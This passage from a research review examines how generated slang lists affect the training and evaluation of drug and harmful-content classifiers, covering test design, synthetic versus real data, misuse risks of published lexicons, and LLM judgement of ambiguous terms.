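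A program that trains for too long starts to memorise its training sentences and gets worse at handling new ones. To pick a stopping point, the researchers built a set of examples with ChatGPT's help. They asked it for euphemisms for each drug, then found three forum sentences containing each drug's name and replaced the name with a generated euphemism. Then they showed ChatGPT a demonstration, had it write examples with and without euphemisms, and used a word filter to catch faulty ones. The set had 132 examples, 66 with a euphemism and 66 with a corresponding word or phrase in its ordinary sense.

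For the final test, the researchers used real posts, because ChatGPT's sentences could reflect only how ChatGPT uses the terms. They chose 22 terms from the DEA's 2018 list, one for each of 22 kinds of drug, and collected 20 Reddit sentences for each term, checking by hand that it referred to the drug. They put these 440 sentences into a much larger body of text, about 90 million tokens in all, so that the test would match how people use such terms and how rarely they do.

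The researchers also deleted any of the 22 test terms that appeared in ChatGPT's list. Otherwise, they might have stopped training when CAMIT happened to do best on those terms, and the test would no longer have shown how well it performed on unfamiliar ones. Deleting them was necessary because the DEA list has been public since 2018, so ChatGPT's training data probably included many of the terms.

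The table compares CAMIT with the two earlier methods that found anything. At the top-20 setting, a program uses its 20 best guesses for a hidden term. Precision is given per thousand.

| Method | Precision, top 5 | Recall, top 5 | Precision, top 10 | Recall, top 10 | Precision, top 20 | Recall, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues' masked-word method | 0.03‰ | 0.04 | 0.05‰ | 0.08 | 0.06‰ | 0.10 |
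| An extension of it to phrases | 0.02‰ | 0.00 | 0.05‰ | 0.00 | 0.01‰ | 0.06 |
| CAMIT | 2.58‰ | 0.03 | 4.21‰ | 0.15 | 4.61‰ | 0.53 |

At top 20, CAMIT found about 233 of the 440 uses and had 76 times the precision of the best earlier method. But it raised about 216 false alarms for every use it found, or about 50,000 in total. Not all of these were mistakes, because the test counted only the 22 chosen terms as correct. If CAMIT flagged a different well-known euphemism in the text, that counted as a false alarm.

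The researchers checked some of the other flagged terms by hand and published five that they considered genuine. One is "holy grail", but the writer of the example seems to use the phrase in its ordinary sense, for the drug they would most like to find, so hand-checking can also let mistakes through.

The development set was unlikely to reveal the false alarms. Fifty thousand mistakes in 90 million tokens is about one in 1,800. A program with that error rate would probably make no mistakes on 66 innocent examples, so its precision would look perfect. The 66 examples may have been harder than average, but a small set with equal numbers of harmful and innocent examples is still a poor measure of precision on text where harmful ones are this rare.

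The real test has its own weaknesses. It includes only 22 different terms, so a recall of 0.53 could mean that CAMIT nearly always recognised half of them and nearly always missed the rest. The researchers also used word2vec to narrow down the DEA list before choosing test terms, and CAMIT uses word2vec to select its training sentences, so the test may contain too few of the terms CAMIT is most likely to miss.

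These results don't show whether ChatGPT was a good source for the development set. The researchers tested other choices, such as the number of training rounds and the language model inside CAMIT, but didn't compare ChatGPT's examples with a development set made from real posts. They had already checked 440 sentences by hand, so checking another 132 would have added 30% to that work.

### Twenty entries for every drug

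The published ChatGPT list covers 21 drugs and has exactly 20 entries for each, so the prompt presumably asked for 20. The number of street names in actual use varies by drug, from hardly any to dozens.

Several of the lists start with familiar names and then repeat a pattern. For ketamine, the last 13 entries are all K followed by a hyphen and an ordinary word. For oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, the last 12 are all the same abbreviation followed by a number, usually a dose. The methylphenidate list ends with misspellings and versions of one brand name. The list for GHB, a sedative, includes "GHB" itself. The lists for cocaine and LSD have far fewer entries like these, probably because ChatGPT's training data included more slang for those drugs.

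Asking for a fixed number of terms encourages this padding. A model that runs out of names usually keeps going because it has been trained heavily to follow instructions. Once two or three entries in a row follow a pattern, the model is also more likely to continue it. A few of the formulaic entries may be real slang.

The padding may not have done much harm here. If CAMIT hides the euphemism in the development examples as it does elsewhere, it hardly matters whether the hidden term is real. The innocent examples are a bigger problem, because a made-up compound has no ordinary meaning to use in a sentence.

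The same padding would be more harmful in a set of training sentences. If a team wrote 50 sentences for each entry, 650 of the 1,000 ketamine sentences would contain a K-compound. The classifier could do well on them by learning to spot the letter K and a hyphen, which would be little use when people call the drug something else. A team can allow the model to return a shorter list. It can also group the entries by shared word parts before writing sentences, and count each group once.

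### How a circular test hides missed posts

A test is circular if it gets its harmful examples from the same list as the training data. The resulting error is easy to calculate. Let *a* be the share of posts with listed terms that the classifier catches, *b* the share of posts with unlisted terms that it catches, and *c* the share of all relevant posts whose slang is on the list. The classifier's true recall is

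R = c·a + (1 − c)·b

A test built from the list contains only listed terms, so it reports *a*. The overestimate is

a − R = (1 − c)(a − b)

This is zero if the list covers all the slang in use or if the classifier does equally well on unlisted terms. Otherwise it grows as coverage falls and as the classifier depends more on the listed words.

Suppose that 1,000 posts refer to a drug by slang and that the list covers 30% of them. The numbers are invented.

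| Slang in the post | Posts | Caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the list | 300 | 270 | 90% |
| Not on the list | 700 | 280 | 40% |
| All posts | 1,000 | 550 | 55% |

The test reports a recall of 90%, while the classifier actually misses almost half the posts.

A change can also raise the test score while making the classifier worse. Suppose the team adds thousands more training sentences containing the listed terms. The classifier then catches 98% of the harmful posts with listed terms, but it relies more on those words and catches only 30% of other harmful posts. The reported recall rises from 90% to 98%, while the true recall falls from 55% to about 50%.

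In this formula, *c* is a share of posts, so the coverage figures for GPT-3, which count terms, can't be used as its value. The problem remains even if the training terms come from somewhere else, because a test made from a generated list still leaves out any slang the model doesn't know, and a classifier probably does worse on that slang too.

### Are generated tests easier?

The formula assumes that the test measures *a* correctly, but the measured value may be too high if a model writes the test sentences as well as the terms. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, had language models write new versions of two reading-comprehension tests. The new questions were often valid, but they were easier for language models than the ones people had written.

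*Towards Safer AI Moderation* (Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar difference in content moderation, using macro F1, here the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe text. OpenAI's moderation tool and Llama Guard, a moderation model from Meta, averaged 0.92 on GPT HateCheck, a set of hate-speech test sentences written by a GPT model. They scored 0.77 and 0.74, respectively, on a combination of ten human-labelled datasets, and 0.65 and 0.66 on a separate set of tweets labelled for hate speech.

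Machlovi and colleagues suspect that the moderation models had trained on too much synthetic data and learned its patterns. That is possible, but the two models also scored 0.80 and 0.84 on the original HateCheck, whose sentences people wrote for testing. Short, clear test sentences may be easier to classify than tweets, whoever writes them. The human-labelled data also has errors. For example, a sentence about having eaten yellow snow as a child is labelled unsafe, so a moderation model is marked wrong for classifying it as safe.

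If the classifier is also a language model, it may have another unfair advantage. In research on search engines, *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) found that synthetic tests often overrated systems based on language models, and that GPT-4 as a judge favoured results similar to its own. A team that has one model write the slang, sentences and labels should therefore not use that test to compare the model with others.

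Generated tests can also be hard. *Beyond Static Benchmarks* (2026) had a model write harmful comments while simulating different kinds of people. OpenAI's moderation tool recognised 37% of one set, compared with 68% to 99% of the comments in six existing datasets. On a sample of 100, a majority vote of human readers distinguished the generated harmful comments from harmless ones 96% of the time. These results show that the comments were harmful and hard for the tool to detect, but not that real users write like that. A hard generated test can reveal a classifier's weaknesses, but its difficulty doesn't make the score a better estimate of performance on a platform.

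### Training on text that a model wrote

Most evidence about training comes from generated toxic text, since Wu and Sun's small fine-tuning experiment tested knowledge of slang, not detection of harmful posts. *ToxiLab* (2024) had six open models write harmful text, added it to human-labelled examples, and trained a small classifier on the mixture. It then tested the classifier on 2,500 human-labelled entries per category.

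Prompting alone had mixed success. Gemma refused to write hate speech, and at most 10% of the attempts by Llama 2 and Bloom were usable. Mistral and Vicuna succeeded at least 85% of the time, but even the better models tended to produce repetitive text. Generated insults were also often too blunt to resemble the subtler insults people post.

The researchers then fine-tuned Mistral on a mixture of human-labelled examples about hate, violence and sex and asked it for more text. The table shows the F1 scores of classifiers trained with Mistral's output before and after five rounds of this fine-tuning.

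| Category | Prompting only | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.608 | 0.672 |
| Sexual content | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Violence | 0.700 | 0.713 |
| Self-harm | 0.560 | 0.541 |

The scores rose for the three categories in the fine-tuning mixture and fell slightly for self-harm, which wasn't in it. That suggests the generator needed real examples of the kind of text it was meant to imitate. But real examples didn't always help. When the researchers fine-tuned Mistral on hate speech alone, the classifier scored between 0.540 and 0.590, worse than with prompting. The main results also don't include a classifier trained only on the human-labelled data, so we can't tell from them whether adding generated text helped.

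Pletenev and colleagues compared generated data with human data, though for detoxification, which means rewriting a toxic sentence politely. A model trained on human-written toxic sentences scored 0.481 overall. Models trained on machine-written toxic versions of sentences from the same dataset scored 0.428 to 0.459, a drop of 5% to 11%. The largest drop, about a third, occurred when the starting sentences were film reviews. Pletenev and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the narrow vocabulary of the generated insults, but that can't account for the whole drop, because one of the film-review sets had almost as many different insults as the human data and the model trained on it scored only 0.338.

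Generated examples seem most useful when a team has very little data. *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026), a study of text classification in many languages, found that up to about 100 generated examples were as good for fine-tuning as the same number of human-labelled ones. Beyond that, more human-labelled examples kept improving the results, while the gains from generated ones levelled off. The researchers did nothing to make the generated examples more varied, so a prompt that asks for more variety might delay the plateau.

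Using a model only to label text has similar limits. *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025) found that classifiers trained on a model's labels stopped improving earlier than those trained on human labels, and both the model and the classifiers did worse on rare classes. The difference was negligible for film reviews but larger for harder tasks. Most slang terms for a drug are rare, so a classifier for drug posts could easily have the same problem.

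### Two moderation models from Roblox

Companies nevertheless use synthetic data in working moderation models. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025) describes Roblox Guard 1.0, which the gaming platform Roblox built to check users' prompts to AI systems and the systems' responses. About 45% of its 384,233 training examples are synthetic. One model used Roblox's policies to generate requests designed to provoke violations, three others generated responses, and further models labelled the results.

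To see what this data contributed, they trained another version without it. The table shows F1 scores on three of their tests.

| Test | With synthetic data | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Roblox's own test, written and labelled by people | 79.6% | 20.3% |
| ToxicChat, real prompts from chatbot users | 79.1% | 74.8% |
| XSTest, which includes safe prompts that look risky | 86.4% | 77.1% |

The synthetic data improved results greatly on Roblox's own test but only slightly on the real prompts in ToxicChat. Roblox's test covers rules that the public training data doesn't, such as a ban on directing users to other platforms, so the version without synthetic data had few chances to learn them. The gain on ToxicChat was 4.3 points, and some of that may be due to having nearly twice as much training data. A team that reported only the result on its own test would overstate how much its synthetic data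 helps with ordinary users.

Roblox has also built a classifier for chat messages in which people share or request personal information, such as phone numbers and usernames. Roblox (2025) first trained it on real messages labelled by people. The company worried that the classifier would learn mainly about the most popular social media sites and the most common phrasing, so it generated chat lines about less common kinds of personal information, varying the context, language and type of user. It also had moderators and language models try to get past the classifier, and added their successful attempts to the training data.

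Here the model fills gaps in a collection of real text, which is close to what a team might want from generated slang. Roblox tested the classifier on more than 47,000 real English samples from its platform and got an F1 score of 94%. The score on a public dataset was 45%, although that dataset labels the personal details themselves and doesn't cover attempts to ask for them. Roblox doesn't report how the classifier performs without the generated lines, so the 94% can't be credited to them.

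Even a test made from real posts goes out of date. When Roblox released a second version of the classifier in 2026, it reported that the first version scored only 63% on a refreshed internal test set. Changes in how people write may explain part of the drop, but Roblox also gave the first version only the target user's messages, while the second version uses the surrounding conversation as well.

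Roblox has also published a benchmark of synthetic chats. ROOST, an organisation that supports open-source safety tools, says the benchmark is built around known evasion techniques. Nine models from other developers had F1 scores between 28% and 66% on it, but only between 9% and 32% on Roblox's internal test. This is only weak further evidence that synthetic tests are easier, because F1 also depends on the share of examples that are violations, which Roblox doesn't give for either set. If that share is p, a program that flags everything has an F1 score of 2p/(1 + p), which is 57% when p is 40% and 18% when p is 10%.

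### How to check a classifier

A team that trains on generated terms should get its test terms elsewhere, ideally from people who have read recent posts and haven't seen the generated list. It can then remove any shared terms from the training data, as the researchers did with ChatGPT's list and their 22 test terms. It should also remove misspellings and close variants of the test terms, since training on them would make the test too easy. Splitting one generated list into training and test halves only partly solves the problem, because the test terms would be new to the classifier but still limited to those the chatbot could generate.

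The test posts should also be real. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) offers a useful design, with four sets of 1,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. The first is a random sample, and the second contains posts that Bluesky's moderators had labelled. The third contains unlabelled posts that closely resemble the labelled ones, to find harmful posts the moderators missed. The fourth is used to measure false alarms, because it comes from verified organisations, where harmful posts should be rare.

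A random sample is the best guide to precision, but it may contain few harmful posts. If 1% of posts are about drug sales, 1,000 random posts will include about ten, far too few to measure recall. A set of unlabelled posts that resemble harmful ones is especially promising for finding slang, since a reader may find terms in it that no list includes.

Posts from organisations are probably too easy a test for false alarms, because companies seldom use words that double as drug slang. A classifier also needs hard negatives, which are innocent examples that closely resemble harmful ones. The *ToxiLab* classifier flagged "That's a killer move in chess!", apparently because of the word "killer". The data for a drug classifier should include "I can get you a bigger pot by Friday", labelled as innocent, and a similar sentence in which "pot" means marijuana.

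*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a moderation model trained on such pairs. For each harmful subcategory, its developers generated harmless examples with the same topic and similar vocabulary but a different purpose. They warn that freely generated prompts tend to be too clean and uniform, which makes a classifier look more accurate than it is. They therefore based the style of their own prompts on real text. For a test set, collecting real innocent uses is safer, and these are easy to find for any common word.

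Finally, the team should report results separately for posts whose slang is on the generated list and posts whose slang isn't. Suppose reviewers find 200 drug posts by reading a forum without searching for particular terms. The share of posts with listed slang estimates *c*, and the classifier's recall on each group gives *a* and *b*. With the invented figures used earlier, the groups would have 60 and 140 posts, enough to estimate each recall to within about eight percentage points. The estimate is less reliable if one popular term accounts for most of a group, so the team should also report how many different terms each group contains.

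## Can a generated list leak harmful detail or help people avoid detection?

A list good enough to train a drug classifier could also help someone buy or sell drugs. Carpenter and Altman put their GPT-3 lexicon and the code behind it online. They acknowledged that people could use the method to evade monitoring and that it might influence new slang, but they considered the risk minor and thought the benefit to public health far outweighed it.

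That was a judgement rather than a research finding. No study appears to have measured how much a generated list helps buyers, sellers or evaders, so the evidence on both sides is indirect.

### Buyers and sellers

Most posts in the Thai study of drug advertising contained slang or other substitute wording, so buyers have a use for these words. But a buyer doesn't need a chatbot to find them, since the DEA's lists and various slang dictionaries are public.

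An error such as ChatGPT's confusion of amphetamine with methamphetamine would be a nuisance in a keyword filter, but a buyer who trusted the list could take the wrong drug.

To avoid detection, a seller needs a word that customers understand but the filter doesn't include. Wu and Sun's models easily generated new words, but a new word doesn't help a seller until customers learn it. Altered spellings are probably a bigger risk because readers can often work them out on their own.

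Mendelsohn and colleagues showed that existing codes can evade detection by Perspective API. In the same test, even slurs received lower toxicity scores on average than the ordinary names of the targeted groups, perhaps because the software didn't recognise some slurs as names for groups of people. These results cover only one detector and terms already in use, so they don't show that a chatbot's suggestions would give a seller any advantage.

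### Detail nobody asked for

A chatbot asked for drug slang may also describe the forms a drug comes in, its usual strengths or where people get it, which could help a buyer more than the slang itself. How often this happens is unknown, but the format of the request probably matters. Carpenter and Altman's numbered list left little room for such detail, whereas today's chatbots tend to explain their answers. A slang term can also include the detail itself, like the doses in ChatGPT's oxycodone entries.

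Some of this detail is useful to a classifier. The sales phrases on the Thai team's search list, for example, help separate advertisements from other talk about drugs. A document that collected such phrases would also show a new seller how to write an advertisement.

### What a published list gives away

People who already use slang for a drug learn little from a list of those terms. A list of the words a particular platform blocks is more sensitive, because readers can see which words are missing and use those instead. A platform that announces it filters with a public lexicon has in effect published its blocklist.

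Keeping the list secret makes evasion harder but doesn't prevent it, because people can learn what a filter blocks by seeing which of their posts disappear.

Explanations of how codes work may be more useful to people trying to avoid detection than the codes themselves. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) classify the ways people disguise meaning online and warn that detailed decodings could make those methods easier to copy or extend. They therefore used mostly well-known examples and described the most sensitive decodings only in general terms. They also withheld the text of the TikTok posts they studied, though a data-sharing agreement required that.

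Publicity can also end a code's usefulness. Mendelsohn and colleagues give the example of Willie Horton, a Black man whose crimes featured in a television advertisement for George Bush's 1988 presidential campaign. His name worked as a racist dogwhistle until critics called the advertisement racist. In Congress, the speakers who used the name in 1988 were extremely conservative on average, but those who used it soon afterwards were more liberal. It took a national controversy to expose the code, and posting a list on a research website is unlikely to have the same effect.

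### People with other reasons to use code

A slang list can also harm people who have done nothing wrong. Mendelsohn and colleagues warn that most terms in their glossary, such as "bankers", also have innocent meanings, which may be more common than the hateful ones. Other entries began among the people they now target, such as "goy", a Yiddish word for a non-Jewish person that antisemites have adopted. A filter that blocked the word to protect Jewish users would also block their own use of it.

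Some people use coded language for protection. Mendelsohn and colleagues mention marginalised groups concerned for their safety and people avoiding censorship by authoritarian governments. Firoozfar and colleagues similarly note that knowing how someone has disguised a message doesn't reveal why. A team that asks a chatbot for "coded language used by" such a group could end up with a list of the terms its members use to protect themselves.

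The danger is greatest when someone uses a list to watch individuals. Suppose a filter wrongly flags one in every 200 innocent posts. For a researcher following monthly trends, that may be a small and fairly steady error. But if the errors are independent, a person who writes 200 innocent posts a year has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰) of being wrongly flagged at least once. Carpenter and Altman say they don't condone using their lexicon for censorship or surveillance of individuals, but they can't control what people do with a public file.

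### Where the terms are not public

The argument that the words are public anyway is fairly convincing for well-known drugs but weaker for obscure ones. A generated list for an obscure drug may consist mostly of terms nobody uses, but any real terms in it would be harder to find elsewhere.

The argument is weakest for child sexual abuse material. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such images, compiles the code words offenders use and gives them only to licensed members. Its analysts check that the terms return criminal content, so anyone with a leaked copy could use it to find illegal images. Carpenter and Altman's judgement about drug slang can't be extended to such a list.

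These words are not common knowledge either. According to IWF's *Keywords list*, the list grew from 453 entries in 2019 to 5,247 in December 2020, after a research project. So even specialists started with less than a tenth of the terms they later listed, though offenders may have coined some of the others in the meantime.

A generated list would be a poor substitute for the IWF's list, even if a chatbot agreed to write it. When IWF (2020) announced the expansion of its list, its staff explained that many of the terms look like normal searches and that some count only when combined with other listed words. A plain list of words would lose those combinations. An ordinary team also couldn't safely check the entries, since searching for them could bring up illegal images.

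Restricted sharing still reaches many companies. More than 200 members used IWF's services in 2025, according to IWF's *Our Dynamic Lists*, though those services also include lists of web pages and of hashes, the digital fingerprints of known images. The Tech Coalition, an industry group that works against online child exploitation, reports survey answers from 57 members in its *Annual transparency report 2025*. Of those members, 22 matched content against IWF data and 18 kept internal hash or keyword lists.

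Companies also exchange terms directly, for example through a service from the child-protection organisation Thorn. Stella Polaris' *Keyword Hub* (2021) describes how technology companies use it to share the search terms people enter to look for abuse material. A company can also use a list through a supplier. The moderation company Hive offers, in *Protecting Children's Online Safety with Internet Watch Foundation*, to check customers' text against IWF's keywords. It advises them to test first whether the keywords suit their purpose, which is sensible even when experts have checked the list.

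### What a model provider allows

Providers set their own rules. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), for example, prohibit using its services for illicit goods or the sexual exploitation of children. Making a list to catch drug sellers doesn't fall under that ban, but a seller could send an identical request. The policies contain no general exemption for moderation work, though OpenAI may grant specific partners exceptions case by case, with conditions.

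A stated purpose doesn't guarantee an answer either. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which the company reorganised in October 2026, required its models to follow instructions except in certain categories, where they had to refuse or give a safer, limited answer. Facilitating child abuse was a red line, and neither developers nor users could override the highest-level rules.

OpenAI's usage policies also bar customers from using output to prepare training data, labels or filters for models intended to replace OpenAI's models or services. This could cover a harmful-content classifier, because OpenAI provides moderation tools too. OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) expressly allowed customers to use output to develop classifiers, as long as they didn't distribute or sell them to others. OpenAI's *Services Agreement* prohibits using output to develop competing models "except for a Permitted Exception",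 so a team should check how its agreement defines that phrase before generating training data.

OpenAI's usage policies also ban profiling the people whose posts a team examines or inferring sensitive attributes about them, and law-enforcement uses need OpenAI's approval. Using a model to sort posts by topic is much less likely to break these rules than using it to rank users by how suspicious their vocabulary looks.

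OpenAI monitors activity with classifiers, blocklists and human review, according to its *Transparency & content moderation*. Thousands of requests for drug slang could plausibly trigger a check, even if the requests are legitimate.

Refusals may leave gaps where a list matters most. If a chatbot supplies terms for 18 categories and refuses the two most serious, average coverage could look respectable even though those two have no entries. Safety training may also make some terms rarer in the answers, which is harder to notice than a refusal. Nobody seems to have measured how often current chatbots refuse moderation teams.

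A team should record each refusal as a gap in the list, so that nobody mistakes an empty category for one with no slang. The team can then turn to a specialist body such as IWF, or ask the provider for an approved arrangement.

### Precautions and what they cost

The simplest precaution is to ask the chatbot for terms only, without descriptions, prices or sources. This makes the list harder to check, because a reviewer can't tell from a word alone which meaning it was listed for. If a word is ambiguous, the reviewer may have to find real posts that use it before deciding whether to keep it.

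The team should also remove any detail the model adds anyway. A program can delete everything after each term, but a person has to check the terms themselves for doses and product forms. Removing these details may lower the classifier's recall, since real posts mention them. If a test on real posts shows that they help, the team can keep them in the restricted training data and leave them out of the list it circulates.

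Access to a generated list should depend on how serious the harm is. A list of common names for cannabis needs little protection, while terms for child abuse material should stay with the few people who work on them. The licence for Thorn's *CSAM Classifier*, a program that detects abuse material, is a useful example. It limits access to employees and consultants who need it, forbids passing the software on, and requires customers to report breaches and help recover anything that leaks. Such limits slow the work down, because an engineer who can't see the terms will struggle to explain a false alarm. They also achieve little if the team restricts the list but leaves the prompts, model outputs and training sentences, which contain the same terms, in a shared folder.

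A team can publish its method and totals without the terms, as IWF does with the size of its list, but outsiders then can't check or reuse the entries. Because Carpenter and Altman's lexicon was open, a later study could select opioid terms from it. For sensitive subjects, a reasonable compromise is to publish the precision found in a hand-checked sample and let an outside reviewer inspect the terms under an agreement. Even when the terms are public, quoted examples can compromise people's privacy, so Mendelsohn and colleagues preferred to quote public figures or anonymous accounts.

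A person should review matches before the team penalises anyone. Firoozfar and colleagues recommend using their detection method to support human judgement, not replace it. OpenAI's policies require human review before automated high-stakes actions in areas such as law enforcement, and a referral to the police could be one such action. Human review is probably the most time-consuming precaution. At 30 seconds a post, reading the 9,900 matches from list A in the invented example would take about 83 hours.

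## Does a classifier still need a list if a model can read the context?

A language model could do most of the reading for context, and it would help most with words that also have an innocent meaning. In a 1% sample of tweets from September 2022, Carpenter and colleagues found 492 containing "fenty", which can mean fentanyl or a makeup brand, and 5,895 containing "smack", which can mean heroin or a blow. One of the researchers labelled them all by hand. According to the paper, 33 of the "fenty" tweets and 28 of the "smack" tweets were about opioids.

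A filter that flags every match therefore has a precision of 6.7% (33/492) for "fenty" and 0.5% (28/5,895) for "smack". A reviewer would read about 15 tweets to find one about fentanyl, and about 210 to find one about heroin. The filter's recall on these tweets is 100% because it flags all of them, but its F1 score is only 12.6% for "fenty" and 0.9% for "smack". Removing "smack" from the list would classify 99.5% of these tweets correctly but miss all 28 about heroin.

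The share of relevant posts, called the base rate, depends heavily on where the posts come from. *Monitoring Opioid-Related Social Media Chatter Using Natural Language Processing* describes 5,045 Reddit posts that researchers found using a list of opioid names, including street names, and only 8% were unrelated to opioids. That list also included formal names, which seldom mean anything else, so the platform doesn't fully explain the contrast with the tweets.

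### Judging a known word

Carpenter and colleagues asked four models to tell the opioid tweets from the others. Their prompt described the model as an expert in online slang and asked it to reason about each tweet, then answer "yes", "no" or "unsure". They chose this wording by testing GPT-4 on 100 example tweets. Asking GPT-4 to reconsider its answers made them worse.

The table gives the results, with "unsure" counted as "no". Some of the percentages are calculated from the published counts.

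| Method | "fenty" precision | "fenty" recall | "fenty" F1 | "smack" precision | "smack" recall | "smack" F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 94.6% | 97.2% | 71.9% | 82.1% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 89.2% | 94.3% | 83.3% | 89.3% | 86.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.3% | 75.7% | 82.4% | 75.8% | 89.3% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.0% | 100% | 92.5% | 37.5% | 96.4% | 54.0% |
| Keyword match alone | 6.7% | 100% | 12.6% | 0.5% | 100% | 0.9% |

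All four models did far better than the keyword match. Gemini's precision also depended heavily on the base rate. It wrongly flagged a smaller share of irrelevant tweets for "smack" (0.8%) than for "fenty" (1.3%), but its precision was much lower for "smack" because so few of those tweets were relevant.

The paper's text reports 33 relevant tweets for "fenty", but its tables list 37, and the models' scores match the tables. If 37 is correct, the keyword match would have a precision of 7.5% and an F1 score of 14.0%, which hardly changes the comparison.

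The uncertain tweets matter more, because the labeller marked 102 "smack" tweets as "unsure", compared with 28 as clearly about opioids. If a third of those 102 were about heroin, the number of relevant tweets would more than double. Most of the models' false alarms for "smack" came from this group. GPT-4 and GPT-5 flagged no "smack" tweets that the labeller had marked as clearly unrelated.

A second researcher independently labelled 2,000 tweets from across the study. The two agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.56. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

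κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It rose to 0.69 when "unsure" counted as "no". All the published scores use the first researcher's labels, which include at least one mistake. The researcher missed a tweet's reference to opioids, which all four models caught because the tweet named a company that used to make codeine cough syrup.

The researchers also tried "lean", which can mean a codeine drink. The word appeared in 57,052 tweets, too many to label by hand or to run through all four models. They ran only GPT-4, which had a precision of 50.4% and a recall of 84.3% on the tweets they labelled.

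That recall is probably far too high for the whole set. Carpenter and colleagues labelled every tweet that GPT-4 marked "yes" or "unsure" or failed to process, but only a random 2.25% of those it marked "no". Seven of the roughly 1,300 tweets in that sample were about opioids. At that rate, GPT-4 missed about 311 relevant tweets (7/0.0225) among its "no" answers, and its true recall was about 37%. Because this estimate rests on only seven tweets, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 56%. The same correction lowers the share of "lean" tweets that were about opioids from the published 6.6% to about 1%.

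### Searching without a list

Carpenter and colleagues also tested the models on tweets from users in New York and California, without selecting the tweets by keyword. They compared the models with six existing lexicons, including RedMed and the DEA's list. The table shows the four models, the lexicon with the best F1 score (from a 2018 study by Graves and colleagues) and the DEA list. Again, some figures are calculated from the published scores.

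| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.4% | 74.6% | 76.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.3% | 69.3% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4 | 57.9% | 86.8% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.9% | 96.5% | 54.4% |
| Graves lexicon | 89.8% | 38.6% | 54.0% |
| DEA list | 5.1% | about 19% | 8.0% |

The models' advantage was in recall, which ranged from 69.3% to 96.5%, compared with 5.3% to 38.6% for the lexicons. The DEA list and one other lexicon contained neither "fentanyl" nor "opioid", so both missed a tweet that used both words. RedMed was the only lexicon that included a common brand name for a hydrocodone painkiller.

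But four of the six lexicons had higher precision than any of the models, and only GPT-5 had higher precision than the fifth. A researcher who wants a clean sample of opioid posts, and doesn't mind missing most of them, could still reasonably choose a short list of unambiguous terms. The DEA list did so badly because it contains many ordinary words.

These scores also depend on which tweets the researchers labelled. They labelled 4,062 of about 268,000, including all 171 that GPT-4 had marked "yes" but only 1,500 of those it had marked "no". GPT-4 had flagged 99 of the 114 relevant tweets they found. The test therefore contains few of the relevant tweets that GPT-4 missed, which raises its measured recall and probably that of similar models. The selection may also raise the other methods' measured precision, because false alarms among the unlabelled tweets don't count. Only GPT-4's precision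 covers the whole set, because the researchers labelled every tweet it flagged.

Word lists are also fairly easy to outperform. Carpenter and colleagues left out purpose-built opioid classifiers because they knew of none with public code or training data. They didn't test the GPT-3 lexicon either, so the study can't show whether a generated list does better or worse than a community one.

### Slang that no list contains

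A model that relies on context might recognise a drug word it has never seen. To test this, Carpenter and colleagues took 80 tweets about opioids and 80 unrelated tweets, each containing one of eight ambiguous terms. They replaced each term with the name of a Pokémon to stand in for new slang. Before the replacement, the four models had F1 scores between 88.9% and 100%.

Afterwards, the models averaged 98.1% precision and 58.7% recall, so a typical model found about 47 of the 80 opioid tweets and wrongly flagged about one other tweet. The DEA list found a tenth of the opioid tweets, because those tweets contained other words that were on the list, and RedMed found none.

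The result is encouraging, but Pokémon names aren't quite new slang. The models had certainly seen them in training, and might mistake a drug tweet for one about a game. Some of the opioid tweets also came from the set used to choose the prompt. Precision was near-perfect partly because there were equal numbers of relevant and unrelated tweets. With the same error rates, precision would be about 19% if only 0.5% of tweets were relevant, but one false alarm in 80 is too little data to estimate an error rate.

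A recall of 59% is still useful for discovering terms, because a reader needs only one or two examples to notice a new word. If a word appears in five relevant posts and the model's errors are independent, the model will miss all five only about 1% of the time. Real errors are likely to be correlated, because when one post gives the model little context, the others often do too. Carpenter and colleagues suggest adding words found this way to a lexicon, then searching for them in a larger collection.

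### A list to find posts and a model to judge them

Having a model read everything is expensive. The September 2022 sample contained about 100 million tweets, but only about 63,000 of them contained "fenty", "smack" or "lean", and a model could judge only those. Many teams combine a word list with a model in this way.

If a list selects which posts a model reads, the model never sees relevant posts that contain no listed term. The Graves lexicon matched 38.6% of the relevant tweets in the test without keywords, so even a perfect model reading only those matches could find no more than that. GPT-5 found 74.6% by reading all the labelled tweets. A team would need a much broader list to make up the difference.

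Adding a model makes a broad list more practical. In their 2025 comparison of social media platforms, Carpenter and colleagues removed GPT-3's ambiguous terms because they were counting search results and had no way to check each one. With a model to check the matches, they could have kept those terms. Errors in a generated list also matter less than in a filter that acts alone, because the model can reject most matches for a wrong term. How many matches the model has to check depends on how common the word is. In the three-word search, "lean" alone accounted for 90% of the tweets.

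*Silent Signals, Loud Impact* used this approach for dogwhistles in 2024. The researchers searched Reddit comments and US Congressional records for terms from Mendelsohn and colleagues' glossary and found about 7.1 million matches. They took a random sample of 100,000 and had GPT-4 judge whether each used the term in its coded sense. The prompt included the term's coded meaning and up to ten passages that contained it, so the model could compare them. GPT-4 judged each passage three times, and the researchers kept only those it labelled as coded every time. This left 16,550 examples of 298 dogwhistles.

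In a small preliminary test, about 96% of the passages GPT-4 chose were correct. The researchers then checked 400 passages from the finished dataset and found that 85.3% were correct, or 89.4% counting those where the word had a coded meaning not given in the glossary. Most of the remaining errors came from people discussing a coded meaning without endorsing it, such as a member of Congress criticising Islamophobia. Requiring three matching answers also lowered recall, which is acceptable for collecting clear examples but less so for moderation.

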